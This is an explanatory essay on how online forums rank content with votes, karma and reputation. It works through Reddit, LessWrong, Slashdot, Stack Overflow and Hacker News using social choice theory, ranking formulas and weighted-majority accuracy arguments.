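# Karma, reputation and reader-chosen filters as ways for online communities to select content

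## Selecting content as a collective decision

Members of online communities such as Reddit, Slashdot and LessWrong write the content and also sort it, by voting posts and comments up or down. The votes determine how prominent each item is and add up to a running score for its author, which most sites call karma. On some sites, karma determines what the author may do and how much the author's own votes count. Together these parts make up a voting system, with an electorate, ballots and a counting rule.

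Online communities use karma, reputation and reader-chosen filters because their members post more than anyone can read. Lampe and Resnick (2004), in *Slash(dot) and Burn*, studied the technology news site Slashdot, where the median story in 2003 drew 257 comments and some drew 1,000 or more. Over two months that summer, the site received 489,948 comments, about 8,000 a day. Public consultations have the same problem. Janssens and Van De Putte (2026), in *Sorting Methods for Online Deliberation*, looked at 19 cases in which cities and other bodies collected citizens' proposals online. The median case had 628 proposals and the largest had 18,859. Even the smallest had 83, which they think is too many for a typical user.

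All this has to be put in some order, and the order matters because people who search the web mostly look at the top of the list and seldom go past the first page of results. Simple orders have drawbacks. If the newest item comes first, members gain by reposting the same thing every other day. A random order removes that incentive, but the first twenty items a reader sees may be ones that hardly anybody liked, and upvotes no longer help an item get seen.

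A community can select content by appointing moderators, who have standing authority to remove, approve or highlight it, by counting members' votes, or by letting each reader decide. Readers can decide for themselves with, for instance, a threshold filter, which hides everything scored below a number the reader picks. Most sites combine these methods. On Slashdot, paid editors chose the stories, readers scored the comments, and each reader could set a threshold. Reddit shows the highest-scoring comments first by default, but, as *What Is Reddit?* explains, a reader can switch to the newest, or to "controversial" comments with many votes both ways. Janssens and Van De Putte found that six of the eight consultation platforms they surveyed let users change the order.

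### The vocabulary of social choice

Social choice is the study of rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. It goes back to Condorcet and Borda in eighteenth-century France. In the basic model described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, each of n voters casts a vote, and the full list of votes is called a profile. An aggregation rule is a function that assigns an outcome to every possible profile. With two options, a vote for one counts as +1 and a vote for the other as −1. Majority rule adds up the votes and picks the winner by the sign of the total. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote by a number called the voter's weight.

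Two properties of such rules matter for forums. A rule is anonymous if the outcome stays the same when voters swap ballots, and neutral if it treats every option the same way. Giving voters unequal weights breaks anonymity, and starting comments by well-regarded authors at a higher score breaks neutrality. Either practice may be sensible, but it needs a reason.

Selecting content for a forum most resembles electing a committee, because many places have to be filled at once. *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (Revel, Milli and colleagues, 2025) models a comment section this way, using approval ballots, on which voters mark every option they accept without ranking them.

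| Term | Committee election | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | People on the register | Members who visit and vote |
| Options | Candidates | Posts or comments |
| Approval ballot | Marks beside all acceptable candidates | The set of items a member has upvoted |
| Aggregation rule | Count the marks | Count the upvotes |
| Outcome | The k candidates with most marks | The k items at the top of the page |

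Suppose 100 members vote on which ten comments a page will show. Sixty of them upvote the same ten comments, and the other forty upvote ten different ones. The larger group's comments score 60 each and the smaller group's score 40 each, so the page shows only the larger group's choices. Selecting the highest-scoring comments produces this result even without cheating or miscounting.

Forum voting only roughly matches approval voting. Approval ballots don't allow downvotes, while a site that does in effect takes votes of +1, 0 and −1. The zero is also ambiguous on a forum, because a member who didn't vote on a post may simply not have scrolled far enough to see it, whereas an empty box on a paper ballot means that the voter did not accept that candidate.

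### How a forum differs from an election

*A Puff of Steem* (Kiayias, Livshits and colleagues, 2018) analyses Steemit, a blockchain-based site that pays users for popular posts, and treats voting on posts as a special case of social choice. The paper notes that voters in a political election have time to go through the whole ballot, whereas a forum has too many posts for that. Its model therefore gives each voter an "attention span", the fixed number of posts the voter sees, counting from the top of the list.

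A raw count of upvotes mixes how good an item is with how many people saw it. If 1,000 members see a comment and 5 percent upvote it, it scores 50. It ranks above a comment that only 100 members see and 30 percent upvote, which scores 30. Janssens and Van De Putte accept approvals as a rough measure of quality only once enough people have inspected an item. Otherwise, mediocre items can stay at the top because more people see and upvote them there.

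Votes on a forum also arrive one after another, usually with the running total visible. This weakens one of the main arguments for trusting a large vote, Condorcet's jury theorem. If a question has a correct answer, and voters judge it independently, each with the same probability above one half of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. With voters who are right 60 percent of the time, a majority of 11 is right about 75 percent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 percent. But if 100 of those 101 voters copy the first, the group is right only 60 percent of the time.

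Real readers fall somewhere between voting independently and copying each other. *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), which describes an experiment that inserted random votes into Reddit's live rating system, cites an earlier test in an online music market. Researchers there inverted the songs' popularity ranking, and over time the songs falsely shown as popular became popular. Kiayias and colleagues nevertheless consider it acceptable, even desirable, for members to react to each other's evaluations. They have a point, since a high score can bring a neglected post to people who then judge it for themselves, but the influence is harmful when people vote based on the score instead of their own judgment of the post.

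Voters also select themselves, so they may not resemble the people who read or write. Of the Slashdot users who scored comments during two months in the summer of 2003, 32 percent posted nothing in that period. This difference matters politically in public consultations, because many citizens lack the skills or motivation to take part online. Janssens and Van De Putte point out that a minority on the platform may not be a minority in the city.

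One account also does not always mean one person. Most forums let anyone register with almost no effort or expense, so one person can run many accounts to gain votes or reputation, which is called a Sybil attack. The link-sharing site Digg relaunched with an open beta on January 14, 2026, and closed again on March 14. TechSpot (2026) reports that its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, largely blamed AI and spam bots. In a statement quoted by The Daily Dot, Mezzell conceded that the company's countermeasures had not been enough and wrote that a site that cannot trust that its votes are real has "lost the foundation".

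Kiayias and colleagues apply a general result, Gibbard's theorem, to conclude that no non-trivial system of voting on posts can be strategy-proof, meaning that no voter could ever gain by voting insincerely. Elections have the same weakness, but forums offer more opportunities for manipulation because a manipulator can watch the totals, vote again in the next round and use extra accounts.

Forum members vote continually, and the results of each vote affect who takes part in later ones. Members whose contributions rise may stay and write more, while those whose contributions are buried may leave. Where a site ties voting power to reputation, the effect is direct, because members whose contributions are voted up gain more weight in later votes.

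### Karma and its three uses

Karma is a running score attached to an account, built mainly from other members' votes on what it has posted. It is one kind of reputation system, a procedure that collects judgements of members' past behaviour and turns them into a score or rank. Reddit's help pages, as quoted by Android Authority, describe karma as only an approximate reflection of upvotes, and awards from other users also count towards it. On Slashdot, members could also earn karma by submitting a story that the editors used.

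Sites put the number to three different uses, which are easy to run together because it is the same number each time.

Readers can use an author's karma score to guess whether a long post is worth their time, even if they are new and know nobody. The score has to be public for this to work, and some sites show it only to administrators. It also has to be read within the setting where it was earned. Citizendium's *Karma system* quotes the designers Randy Farmer and Bryce Glass on eBay, where a seller's feedback score reflects only how that account has behaved in sales there.

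Reputation can determine what a member is allowed to do. On the repair site iFixit, anyone may ask or answer a question, but a member needs 20 points of reputation to comment, 100 to vote down and 20,000 to delete a question or answer. The 20-point threshold is a karma requirement, the minimum score a member needs before they may post, comment or vote.

Karma can also determine how much a person's vote counts. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning, offers ordinary and "strong" votes, and the site's guide by jimrandomh and others lists the value of each. A strong vote moves a score by 1 point if the voter has no karma and by 16 points if the voter has 500,000.

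These uses carry different risks. A reader can ignore a misleading signal. If the threshold for a licence is too high, the people it shuts out can only earn points in whatever ways remain open to them. A weight changes the result for everybody, including readers who never look at anyone's karma.

### One comment from posting to display

In 2003, Slashdot scored comments in whole numbers from −1 to +5. A reply by a registered member with ordinary karma started at +1. By default, the site showed comments that opened a new thread if they scored at least +1, but showed replies only if they scored at least +4. Most readers therefore did not see a new reply from such a member unless they clicked to open it.

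To appear on the default page, the reply needs three more upvotes than downvotes from readers to whom the site has temporarily given votes. Those readers will not see the reply either if they keep the default display settings. If three of them find it and upvote it, the reply reaches +4 and appears on the default page. A reader who had set the threshold at −1 could see it from the start, while one who had set it at +5 still cannot. The upvotes also raise the author's karma. If it rises high enough, the author's next comment starts at +2 and needs only two upvotes to reach +4.

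On Reddit and LessWrong, votes influence what people read largely by changing where content appears on the page. *Improving on the Karma System*, an essay about LessWrong, describes a score that starts around zero and changes with each vote. Ranking algorithms move high-scoring content up the page, often adjusting for its age, and the site automatically minimises low-scoring content. A high score also attracts attention by itself.

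### Standards for judging a system

Lampe and Resnick name four goals for a system of this kind: scoring comments quickly, scoring them accurately, limiting any one voter's influence on a comment, and requiring little effort from voters. Limiting individual influence is part of a broader standard, resistance to manipulation, which also covers coordinated groups and people with many accounts. Two more standards, openness to newcomers and representation of minorities, concern who gets heard and bring the total to six.

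Accuracy is the hardest to define, because most posts have no correct score. Kiayias and colleagues construct an ideal score by assigning each member a degree of liking for each post, from 0 to 1, and adding these up. A list is accurate down to the point where it stops matching the order the community would produce if everyone had judged every post. Lampe and Resnick define accuracy as agreement with the community's norms. Both definitions compare a ranking with the members' own opinions, so a ranking can be perfectly accurate by either one even when the community is wrong.

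The speed of a selection system can be judged against how long a conversation lasts. Half the comments on a typical Slashdot story arrived within three hours, so a good comment that surfaced the next morning had missed most of its readers. The system's treatment of newcomers can be judged by whether a good first post gets a fair look when its author has no record.

To protect minorities, Revel and colleagues borrow a requirement called justified representation. When k items are chosen for n voters, every group of at least n/k voters who all approve the same item must include at least one member who approves a chosen item. In the example of 100 members and ten places, n/k is ten. The page fails the requirement because the group of forty is larger than that and got no places. It would pass if one of the forty's comments replaced one of the sixty's. The requirement is weak, since a proportional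 share for the forty would be four places.

No design does best on all six. Slashdot needed several people to agree before a comment reached +4. This prevented any one person from deciding the score, but it took time. Lampe and Resnick consider giving early votes more weight, which would surface good comments sooner but give the first voters more power and leave later voters more mistakes to correct. Reducing voters' effort can also reduce accuracy. Slashdot's voters read as they normally would and scored only comments they thought deserved a different score. This took little effort but left many late comments without votes.

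## How votes become a ranking

A late comment with few votes is hard to rank, because two upvotes are weak evidence of what other readers would think. Much of the difference between counting rules is in how they treat such comments. Suppose comment A has 9 upvotes and 1 downvote, B has 2 upvotes and no downvotes, and C has 60 upvotes and 40 downvotes. Three common rules would each rank a different one first.

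| Rule | A (9 up, 1 down) | B (2 up, 0 down) | C (60 up, 40 down) | Top comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes minus downvotes | 8 | 2 | 20 | C |
| Share of upvotes | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.60 | B |
| Wilson lower bound (95%) | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.50 | A |

### Difference, share and lower bound

The simplest score is U − D, where U is the number of upvotes and D the number of downvotes. Miller (2009), in *How Not To Sort By Average Rating*, objects that it favors items with more votes. An item with 5,500 upvotes and 4,500 downvotes scores 1,000, while one with 600 and 400 scores only 200, although 55 percent of voters approved of the first and 60 percent approved of the second. Miller assumes that a site should measure the share of voters who approve. But if everyone had seen both items, and those who didn't vote were indifferent, the first item would have pleased more people on balance. The objection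 is much stronger when one item has more votes only because more people saw it.

Ranking items by their share of upvotes, U/(U + D), removes the advantage of a large audience, but a single upvote with no downvotes is enough for a perfect score. An item with two upvotes and no downvotes therefore ranks above one with 100 upvotes and one downvote.

Miller's remedy is a formula that the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. It treats the votes as a sample from a larger vote in which every reader takes part, and asks how low the share of upvotes in that full vote could plausibly be:

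lower bound = [p + z²/(2n) − z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of votes, and z sets the degree of caution, with 1.96 giving the usual 95 percent interval. For comment A, p is 0.9 and n is 10, so the bound is (0.9 + 0.192 − 0.267)/1.384, or about 0.60. B drops from 1.00 to 0.34 because it has only two votes. C has a hundred and drops only from 0.60 to 0.50.

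Reddit adopted this method for comments in 2009 and named it "Best". Stack Overflow's *Alternate Sorting Orders* (2009) quotes the explanation the cartoonist Randall Munroe wrote for Reddit. A comment with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote may rank above one with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. If that is a mistake, the comment's high position soon brings it more votes, which correct the ranking. LessWrong then copied the method from Reddit for its comments.

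The choice of z also affects the order. *The confidence sort in pure Python (from Reddit's codebase)* (amix, 2016) gives z as about 1.28, which corresponds to an 80 percent interval. At that setting, A still leads with 0.72, but B moves just ahead of C, 0.55 to 0.54.

A simpler way to handle small samples is to add imaginary votes before calculating the share of upvotes. With one extra upvote and one extra downvote each, A scores 0.83, B 0.75 and C 0.60. With five of each, C passes B, 0.59 to 0.58. In *Bayesian Average Ratings*, Miller (2012) came to prefer this kind of approach, finding it more flexible than the Wilson bound. With any formula, a site still has to decide how much to distrust a comment with few votes.

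The Wilson bound also assumes that the people who vote on a comment are a random sample of its readers, but on forums they aren't, and many readers who find a comment mediocre don't vote. For that reason, Miller suggests that upvotes per page view may be more useful. If 1,000 people read A and 50 read B, then 0.9 percent of A's readers upvoted it, against 4 percent of B's. The formula also did not end the advantage of posting early, according to *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019).

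Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, considered the Wilson bound but kept ranking answers by upvotes minus downvotes. Its questions rarely drew more than 30 answers, and it had far fewer votes than Reddit, partly because each user could cast only 30 a day. It also worried that seeing an answer with a lower score above one with a higher score would confuse people. This concern is reasonable, since members can check a ranking by difference at a glance, while most would need a calculator to check one based on the Wilson bound.

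### Scores that fade with age

A front page for news needs turnover, so its ranking has to set votes against age. Reddit once published its code for the "hot" order, in a version with copyright dates from 2006 to 2014:

hot = sign(U − D) × log₁₀(max(|U − D|, 1)) + t/45,000

The sign is +1, 0 or −1, and t is the time of posting, in seconds since a fixed moment in December 2005. Because of the logarithm, going from 10 net upvotes to 100 adds as much to the score as going from 1 to 10. Because 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net upvotes to match the score of one posted 12.5 hours later. Newer posts start with higher scores, and a post's score doesn't shrink as it ages.

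If A, B and C were posts of the same age, C would rank first. With the same votes, A would tie with C if it were posted about five hours later, and B if it were posted 12.5 hours later.

Miller (2015), in *Deriving the Reddit Formula*, tried to work out what such a formula could be maximising. Suppose a visitor reloads the page at random moments, on average every S seconds. The chance that the visitor hasn't yet seen a post that is t seconds old is e^(−t/S). Count a new post the visitor likes as +1, a new post the visitor dislikes as −1, and anything already seen as 0. If past votes indicate how likely the visitor is to like the post, its expected value is

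(U − D)/(U + D + 2) × e^(−t/S)

Taking logarithms, which leaves the order unchanged, gives nearly the Reddit formula for posts with more upvotes than downvotes. The constant in Reddit's code fits a visitor who returns every 5.43 hours. Reddit's version does not divide by the number of votes, so it favours posts that attract many votes, even when a large proportion are negative. If the posts are the same age, dividing gives A a score of 0.67, B 0.50 and C 0.20, which moves C from first place to last. Miller did not recommend replacing the old formula outright, because the model treats every liked post as equally valuable and would move exceptional ones down the ranking too quickly.

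Hacker News, a technology news site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator, used a different kind of fading. *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) reconstructs the rule from code that the site's developers had released:

rank = (score − 1)^0.8 / (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

On Hacker News, a story with 41 points two hours after posting would need about 191 points at six hours to keep the same rank value. Under Reddit's formula, a post needs about 2.1 times as many net upvotes to make up for four more hours of age, however old it is. The corresponding factor on Hacker News is nearly 4.8 between the second hour and the sixth, but only about 1.5 between the twentieth and the twenty-fourth. An old version of the ranking notes for Lemmy, an open-source forum program, combines the two approaches by dividing a logarithm of the score by the same power of age that Hacker News uses.

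The Hacker News penalties added editorial judgment to the ranking, and voters had no say in them. A post without a link kept 40 percent of its rank value, and an image or a story from a listed "lightweight" site kept at most 30 percent. A story with more than 20 comments, and more comments than points, lost rank as controversial. With 50 points and 100 comments, for example, it kept about a quarter of its value. The live site may have differed from the released code even in 2009, since its operators could change the constants while the server was running.

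### Reddit's current feeds

Reddit no longer relies on one public formula. Its ranking for r/popular, a feed of active posts from across the site, is proprietary. To infer how it worked, Chan, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media*, recorded the top 100 posts every two minutes from March 2022 to February 2023 and analysed a sample of 10,000 posts. A post with twice as many votes in the previous ten minutes as an otherwise similar post had 161 percent higher odds of still being in the top 50 two minutes later. A post twice as old as an otherwise similar one had 39 percent lower odds.

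When the researchers matched similar posts, those with more than 11 comments in ten minutes also had about 11 percent higher odds of moving up. A comment that attacks a post may therefore help it rise, which could not happen under the old "hot" formula. Much of the variation remained unexplained, and the data come from a feed that Reddit has since begun to retire.

In December 2025 Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced that r/popular would stop being a default feed, complaining that it mainly showed what the most active users liked (The Express Tribune, *Reddit plans to retire r/popular in favor of personalized feeds*, 2025). In October 2026 the company began splitting its home page into two feeds. "For You" mixes posts from communities the reader has joined with personal recommendations, while "Following" shows only posts from the joined communities (Oberoi, *Reddit is taking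 a page out of TikTok's book*, 2026). A personalised feed has no single winner, because each reader gets a different order. The theorems of social choice are more useful where readers share an order, as in a comment thread sorted by score.

### What the theorems cover

May's theorem, which Kenneth May proved in 1952, concerns a choice between two options, where each voter picks one or abstains. It shows that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions. The rule must give a result for every combination of votes, treat voters alike (anonymity) and treat the options alike (neutrality). It must also respond positively to changes of mind, so that if an option is tied or ahead and a voter moves towards it, that option wins.

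The theorem applies to the choice between showing and hiding a single comment. If an upvote is a vote to show it and a downvote is a vote to hide it, majority rule shows the comment when upvotes outnumber downvotes. A rule that requires a score of +4 to show the comment favours hiding, so it isn't neutral.

May's theorem does not justify ranking two comments by their net scores. Suppose two members upvote comment X and downvote comment Y, while three others upvote Y and don't vote on X. X scores 2 and Y scores 1, so X ranks higher, though three of the five members rated Y higher. This happens because a member who upvotes one comment and downvotes the other moves the gap between them by two points, while a member who votes on only one moves it by one.

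Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers rules that turn ranked ballots into one collective ranking. It assumes at least three options, a finite number of voters, and a rule that works for every possible set of ballots. If all voters prefer one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. The collective order of any two options must also depend only on how voters rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Arrow proved that the only rules meeting these conditions are dictatorships, in which one voter's strict preferences always prevail.

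Upvotes and downvotes are not rankings, so Arrow's theorem does not apply to them directly. A member who upvotes both A and B hasn't shown which one they think is better. Under all three rules in the table, votes on C cannot change the order of A and B if the votes on A and B stay the same, so these rules satisfy a version of independence without a dictator. In practice, this holds only if members judge each comment by itself. If some members upvote only the two best comments they see, an excellent new comment may take upvotes from A but not from B, which can reverse their order.

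The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved separately in the 1970s, covers voting rules that use ranked ballots to pick one winner without chance. If at least three options can win and voters may hold any ranking, then either one voter always decides the winner or some voter can sometimes gain by voting strategically, which means submitting a false ranking.

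This theorem doesn't directly cover forums either, since forums use other kinds of ballot and rank all the posts. Gibbard also proved a broader result that allows any kind of ballot. If a procedure doesn't involve chance, has at least three possible outcomes and has no dictator, then at least one participant could have preferences for which no ballot is best regardless of what the others do. Kiayias and colleagues apply this result to voting on posts, which they class as cardinal, meaning that voters express how much they like each post.

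The broader result doesn't establish how common or harmful strategic voting is. It also assumes that members may have any preferences over the outcomes. In an approval vote for a single winner, a member who cares only whether the winner is acceptable can do no better than to approve exactly the options they find acceptable. Forum members often also care about other things, such as how high a post's total goes.

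### Voting towards a target total

LessWrong asks members to upvote what they want to see more of and downvote what they want to see less of. Some members vote to bring a post's total closer to the number they think it deserves. One member described upvoting a clever joke that had 5 points and withdrawing the vote after the joke reached 70.

With this kind of voting, the result can depend on who votes last. Suppose 24 members, each with a one-point vote, see a comment with 0 points. Twelve think it deserves 5 points and the other twelve think it deserves 15. If the members with the lower target vote first, five of them upvote and the rest leave the total at 5. The others then raise it to 15. If the members with the higher target vote first, all twelve upvote, and the others bring the total back down from 12 to 5. If all 24 members had instead ignored the total and upvoted because they liked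 the comment, it would have reached 24 in either order.

If all 24 kept returning to adjust their votes, the total would settle at 5, because the members with the higher target would run out of votes to add. But people rarely check back so diligently, and even the member who withdrew the vote on the joke admitted to not always doing so.

Members of LessWrong have argued about whether it is legitimate to consider a post's current total when voting on it. Supporters argue that votes decide how prominent a post is, so voting to adjust its prominence is what it means to want more or less of it. They don't want jokes to outrank substantial comments just because many people each find them mildly funny. They also worry that a mildly bad comment could sink to −80 if everyone who disliked it voted without looking at the total, which would feel very punishing to its author.

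The critics reply that such pile-ups would be rare because members have different standards and wouldn't all vote the same way. They think a post has earned a high score if it persuades 100 people with different standards to upvote it. Their main complaint is that voting towards a target loses information. When people vote their own reaction, an author who gets 25 points from 10 votes learns that ten people cared and roughly how strongly. With target voting, those figures also depend on the total when each voter arrived. Members can't easily avoid this problem by voting for the total that the average reader would want, because people are poor at guessing what others think.

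One member defended target voting by arguing that a system shouldn't depend on members refraining from strategy, since that rewards the least scrupulous. The member later withdrew this argument, conceding that LessWrong's karma already depends on most people not abusing it. A critic also accepted some target voting, now that members knew it was happening. The critics seem to me to have the better case where karma is feedback to an author, and the defenders where it only decides a post's place on the page.

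Hiding the totals would make target voting impossible, but visible totals may also help good content surface. In *Sequential Voting Promotes Collective Discovery in Social Recommendation Systems*, Celis, Krafft and Kobe (2016) had paid participants vote on explanations for short online courses, with running totals either visible or hidden. Other participants then studied the top two explanations from each group. Those who got explanations chosen with visible totals reported learning more, though their test scores were not significantly higher. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the totals from that of sorting, because voters who saw the totals also saw the explanations sorted by votes, while the other voters saw them in random order.

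### What a vote should mean

A comment's total score adds together downvotes cast for different reasons. A downvote can mean that the comment is false, rude, off topic or too high on the page. One LessWrong member reserved downvotes for clear breaches of conversational norms and for people who persist with a refuted argument, while others use them to express disagreement.

Sites can change what a downvote means by changing the penalty for casting one. In 2009, downvoting on Stack Overflow lowered the voter's own reputation, whereas on Reddit it carried no penalty, and Stack Overflow expected fewer downvotes as a result. Such a penalty can change a ranking even if nobody's opinion changes. If it cut C's downvotes from 40 to 20 and left A's single downvote in place, C's Wilson bound would rise from 0.50 to 0.65, and C would overtake A.

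Sites can also collect two kinds of vote on the same comment. LessWrong lets members vote on a comment's overall quality and, separately, on whether they agree with it. Only the quality vote affects the author's karma and the comment's position, and the agreement total appears beside the quality score.

Suppose each vote counts for one point, and 30 readers find a comment well argued, but 20 of them think its conclusion is wrong. With a single vote per reader, the comment falls to −10 and may disappear from view if those 20 downvote it, or stands at +30 and looks like the community's opinion if they upvote it. If readers vote separately on quality and agreement, the comment can score +30 for quality and −10 for agreement, so others can find the argument and see that most of these voters reject its conclusion. This works only to the extent that members keep the two questions apart. A member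 who upvotes the quality of whatever they agree with still pushes opposing views down the page.

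## How karma becomes voting power

In most of the examples so far, each member's vote counts for one point, but karma can give a member heavier votes, a higher starting score for new posts or extra tools.

### Head starts and unlocked tools

On Slashdot, comments by members with high karma started one point ahead. The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, took its voting system from LessWrong and gives some authors a much larger lead. It automatically casts a strong upvote from each author on their own post, so if an author's strong vote is worth 9 points, the post starts 8 points ahead of a newcomer's. One member noticed that a co-authored post had started at 8 or 9 points because the site counted a strong vote from both authors. When LessWrong introduced strong votes, it also cast them automatically from authors on their own comments. A member objected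 that, since most comments get few votes, a typical comment's score then depended more on who had written it than on what anyone else thought of it.

Stack Overflow unlocks tools in steps as users gain reputation. Stack Overflow (2025) gives the thresholds for ordinary voting, and *A Theory of Moderation* (Stack Overflow, 2009) lists the other thresholds.

| Reputation | What the member may do |
|---|---|
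| 15 | Upvote, and flag posts for moderators |
| 125 | Downvote |
| 500 | Review posts from new users |
| 2,000 | Edit any question or answer |
| 3,000 | Vote to close or reopen questions |
| 10,000 | Vote to delete questions, and use a moderation dashboard |
| 15,000 | Protect posts |
| 20,000 | Vote to delete answers with negative scores |

An ordinary upvote gives the author 10 points and a downvote takes away 2. A member who earns reputation only from upvotes needs two of them to start upvoting, about 300 to vote on closing a question, and about 2,000 to reach the last step.

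The privileges members earn at higher reputation levels matter more than any vote weight. In Stack Overflow's first year, a single member with 3,000 reputation could close a question to new answers, however many upvotes it had. The site's *I Move to Close This Question* (2008) defends this as a check by experienced users on ordinary votes. Under the later rules, members with that much reputation vote on closing instead.

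Since 2025, Stack Overflow has also let members below the voting thresholds cast five "free votes" a week. A free vote changes a post's score but not its author's reputation, so newcomers can influence what readers see without affecting who gains voting power. By October 16, 2025, when Stack Overflow made the feature permanent, members were casting 1,000 to 1,200 free upvotes and 100 to 200 free downvotes a day.

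The arrangement can give authors confusing feedback. Free votes don't count when the site decides whether to ban someone from asking questions. As one user pointed out, a question with five free upvotes and three ordinary downvotes shows a score of +2 but counts as −3 towards a ban. Another user thought this was right, because the people casting free votes know the site less well and counting their votes would encourage people to create extra accounts to escape bans.

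### LessWrong's heavier votes

These are the main steps in LessWrong's scale, as listed in the guide by jimrandomh and others:

| Voter's karma | Normal vote | Strong vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 |
| 250 | 1 | 4 |
| 500 | 1 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 6 |
| 2,500 | 2 | 7 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 8 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 9 |
| 25,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 2 | 11 |
| 100,000 | 2 | 13 |
| 250,000 | 2 | 15 |
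| 500,000 | 2 | 16 (maximum) |

Above 500 karma, a member's karma must very roughly double to add one point to their strong vote. A member with 500,000 karma has 500 times as much as a member with 1,000, but their strong vote carries less than three times the weight. The developers said they had picked numbers that felt right.

A member casts a strong vote by holding the button down instead of clicking it. The developers hoped that good faith and this small inconvenience would keep strong votes rare. Critics replied that the design rewards members who ignore the request to use strong votes sparingly. The criticism has merit, because a member with 100 karma who always votes strongly moves scores by 3 points per vote, while a member with 500,000 karma who votes normally moves them by 2.

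Some members with heavy votes say they use them less as the weight grows, because a 10-point vote would dominate the score of most comments. A jump of that size also reveals who cast the vote, since few members' votes carry that much weight. A member's influence therefore depends on their willingness to use heavy votes as well as on their karma.

### The case for unequal weights

*EigenKarma*, a proposal for a different karma system, observes that people tend to join communities whose members are more skilled than they are, so the median member's skill and the quality of the votes fall as a community grows. One of LessWrong's developers made a related argument from Reddit, where the top posts in many communities have little to do with the community's subject but reached the front page and drew votes from everyone who happened to be there. Giving established members heavier votes limits how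 much such a crowd can change the scores.

There is also a mathematical argument, which Nitzan and Paroush published in 1982. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, present the same result. As in Condorcet's jury theorem, voters judge independently which of two options is right, but here each voter i has their own probability pᵢ of being right. If both options are equally likely to be right beforehand, the most accurate rule is a weighted majority with the weights

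wᵢ = log(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ))

The fraction inside the logarithm is the voter's odds of being right. Odds from independent sources multiply, so a vote from someone who is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds of the chosen option by nine, and a vote from someone who is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by one and a half. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so a site can add up the weighted votes. Someone who is right half the time gets no weight, and someone who is right less often gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other option.

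Suppose five members vote on whether a comment deserves to be shown. One is right 90 percent of the time and the other four 60 percent. With equal votes, the majority is right about 79 percent of the time, less often than the best member alone. The optimal weights are 2.20 for the best member and 0.41 for each of the others. The four have a combined weight of 1.62, so the best member decides and the group is right 90 percent of the time. If the site mistakenly gives the 2.20 weight to one of the other four, the group is right only 60 percent of the time.

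Smaller weights reduce both the gain and the damage. In this table the other four votes count for one point each, and a coin toss settles ties.

| Points for the heavy vote | Accuracy if the 90% voter has it | Accuracy if a 60% voter has it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
| 2 | 84% | 73% |
| 3 | 89% | 67% |
| 5.4 (optimal ratio) | 90% | 60% |

A triple vote captures nearly all the benefit of the optimal ratio. A site that uses the optimal ratio has to pick the right member about 62 percent of the time to do better than equal votes, while 52 percent is enough with a triple vote. The smaller weight is therefore the safer choice for a site that isn't sure who its best judges are.

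Even with the best weights, the most accurate voters don't always decide alone. Shapley and Grofman give the example of two members who are right 90 percent of the time and three who are right 60 percent. The group is right 87.7 percent of the time with equal votes and 92.7 percent with the best weights. Those weights let the two experts decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't. Many sets of weights have this effect, because the result depends only on which groups can outvote which, so a site doesn't need to measure its members' accuracy precisely.

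The formula also shows roughly how steep LessWrong's scale is. If a newcomer with a 1-point strong vote is right 60 percent of the time, a 6-point vote is fair for someone who is right 92 percent of the time, a 10-point vote for 98 percent and a 16-point vote for 99.8 percent. Hardly anyone judges posts that well. If newcomers are right only 55 percent of the time, which is close to chance, the figures fall to 77, 88 and 96 percent, and the scale is much easier to defend.

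### Does karma measure judgement?

Nobody on a forum knows a voter's p. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when a group has to estimate p from each voter's past record, no single rule is best in every case. For voters with short records, they analyse a cautious weight, the observed share of right answers minus one half. Even this weight requires someone to have checked the voter's earlier answers. Karma instead records how other people received what a member wrote, which doesn't directly measure how well the member votes.

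Karma is therefore better evidence about an author's next post than about their next vote, so it is easier to justify giving their posts a head start than giving their votes more weight. Shapley and Grofman point out that if one option is more likely to be right before anyone votes, the other should need more than a simple majority to win. If 80 percent of an author's comments have deserved to be shown, the formula gives the next one a head start equal to about 3.4 votes from people who are right 60 percent of the time.

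Karma is also a total, so it grows with activity and seniority. On LessWrong's scale, someone who has written 1,500 comments that earned 2 points each has a strong vote of 7, while someone with 20 posts that earned 40 points each has a strong vote of 5. An EA Forum member complained that the system favours people whose time is less valuable. He said his own vote counted about 3.5 times as much as that of an academic who was too busy with a successful career to post often.

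Stack Overflow, as quoted in *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), calls reputation "a rough measurement of how much the community trusts you". Trust earned on one subject doesn't necessarily carry over to another. *Contextual Documentation Referencing on Stack Overflow* (2019) examined questions that attracted links to the official Android documentation. The people who asked them had a median reputation of 1,063.5, compared with 86 for those who asked the comparison questions. Many were experts in another subject, often iOS, but beginners at Android. *QDEE* (2018) tested ways of sending new questions to people likely to answer them, and found that choosing people by reputation was largely ineffective. Both studies concern knowledge, and someone may recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written. Still, these results don't support the assumption that a member should have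 the same powers on every subject.

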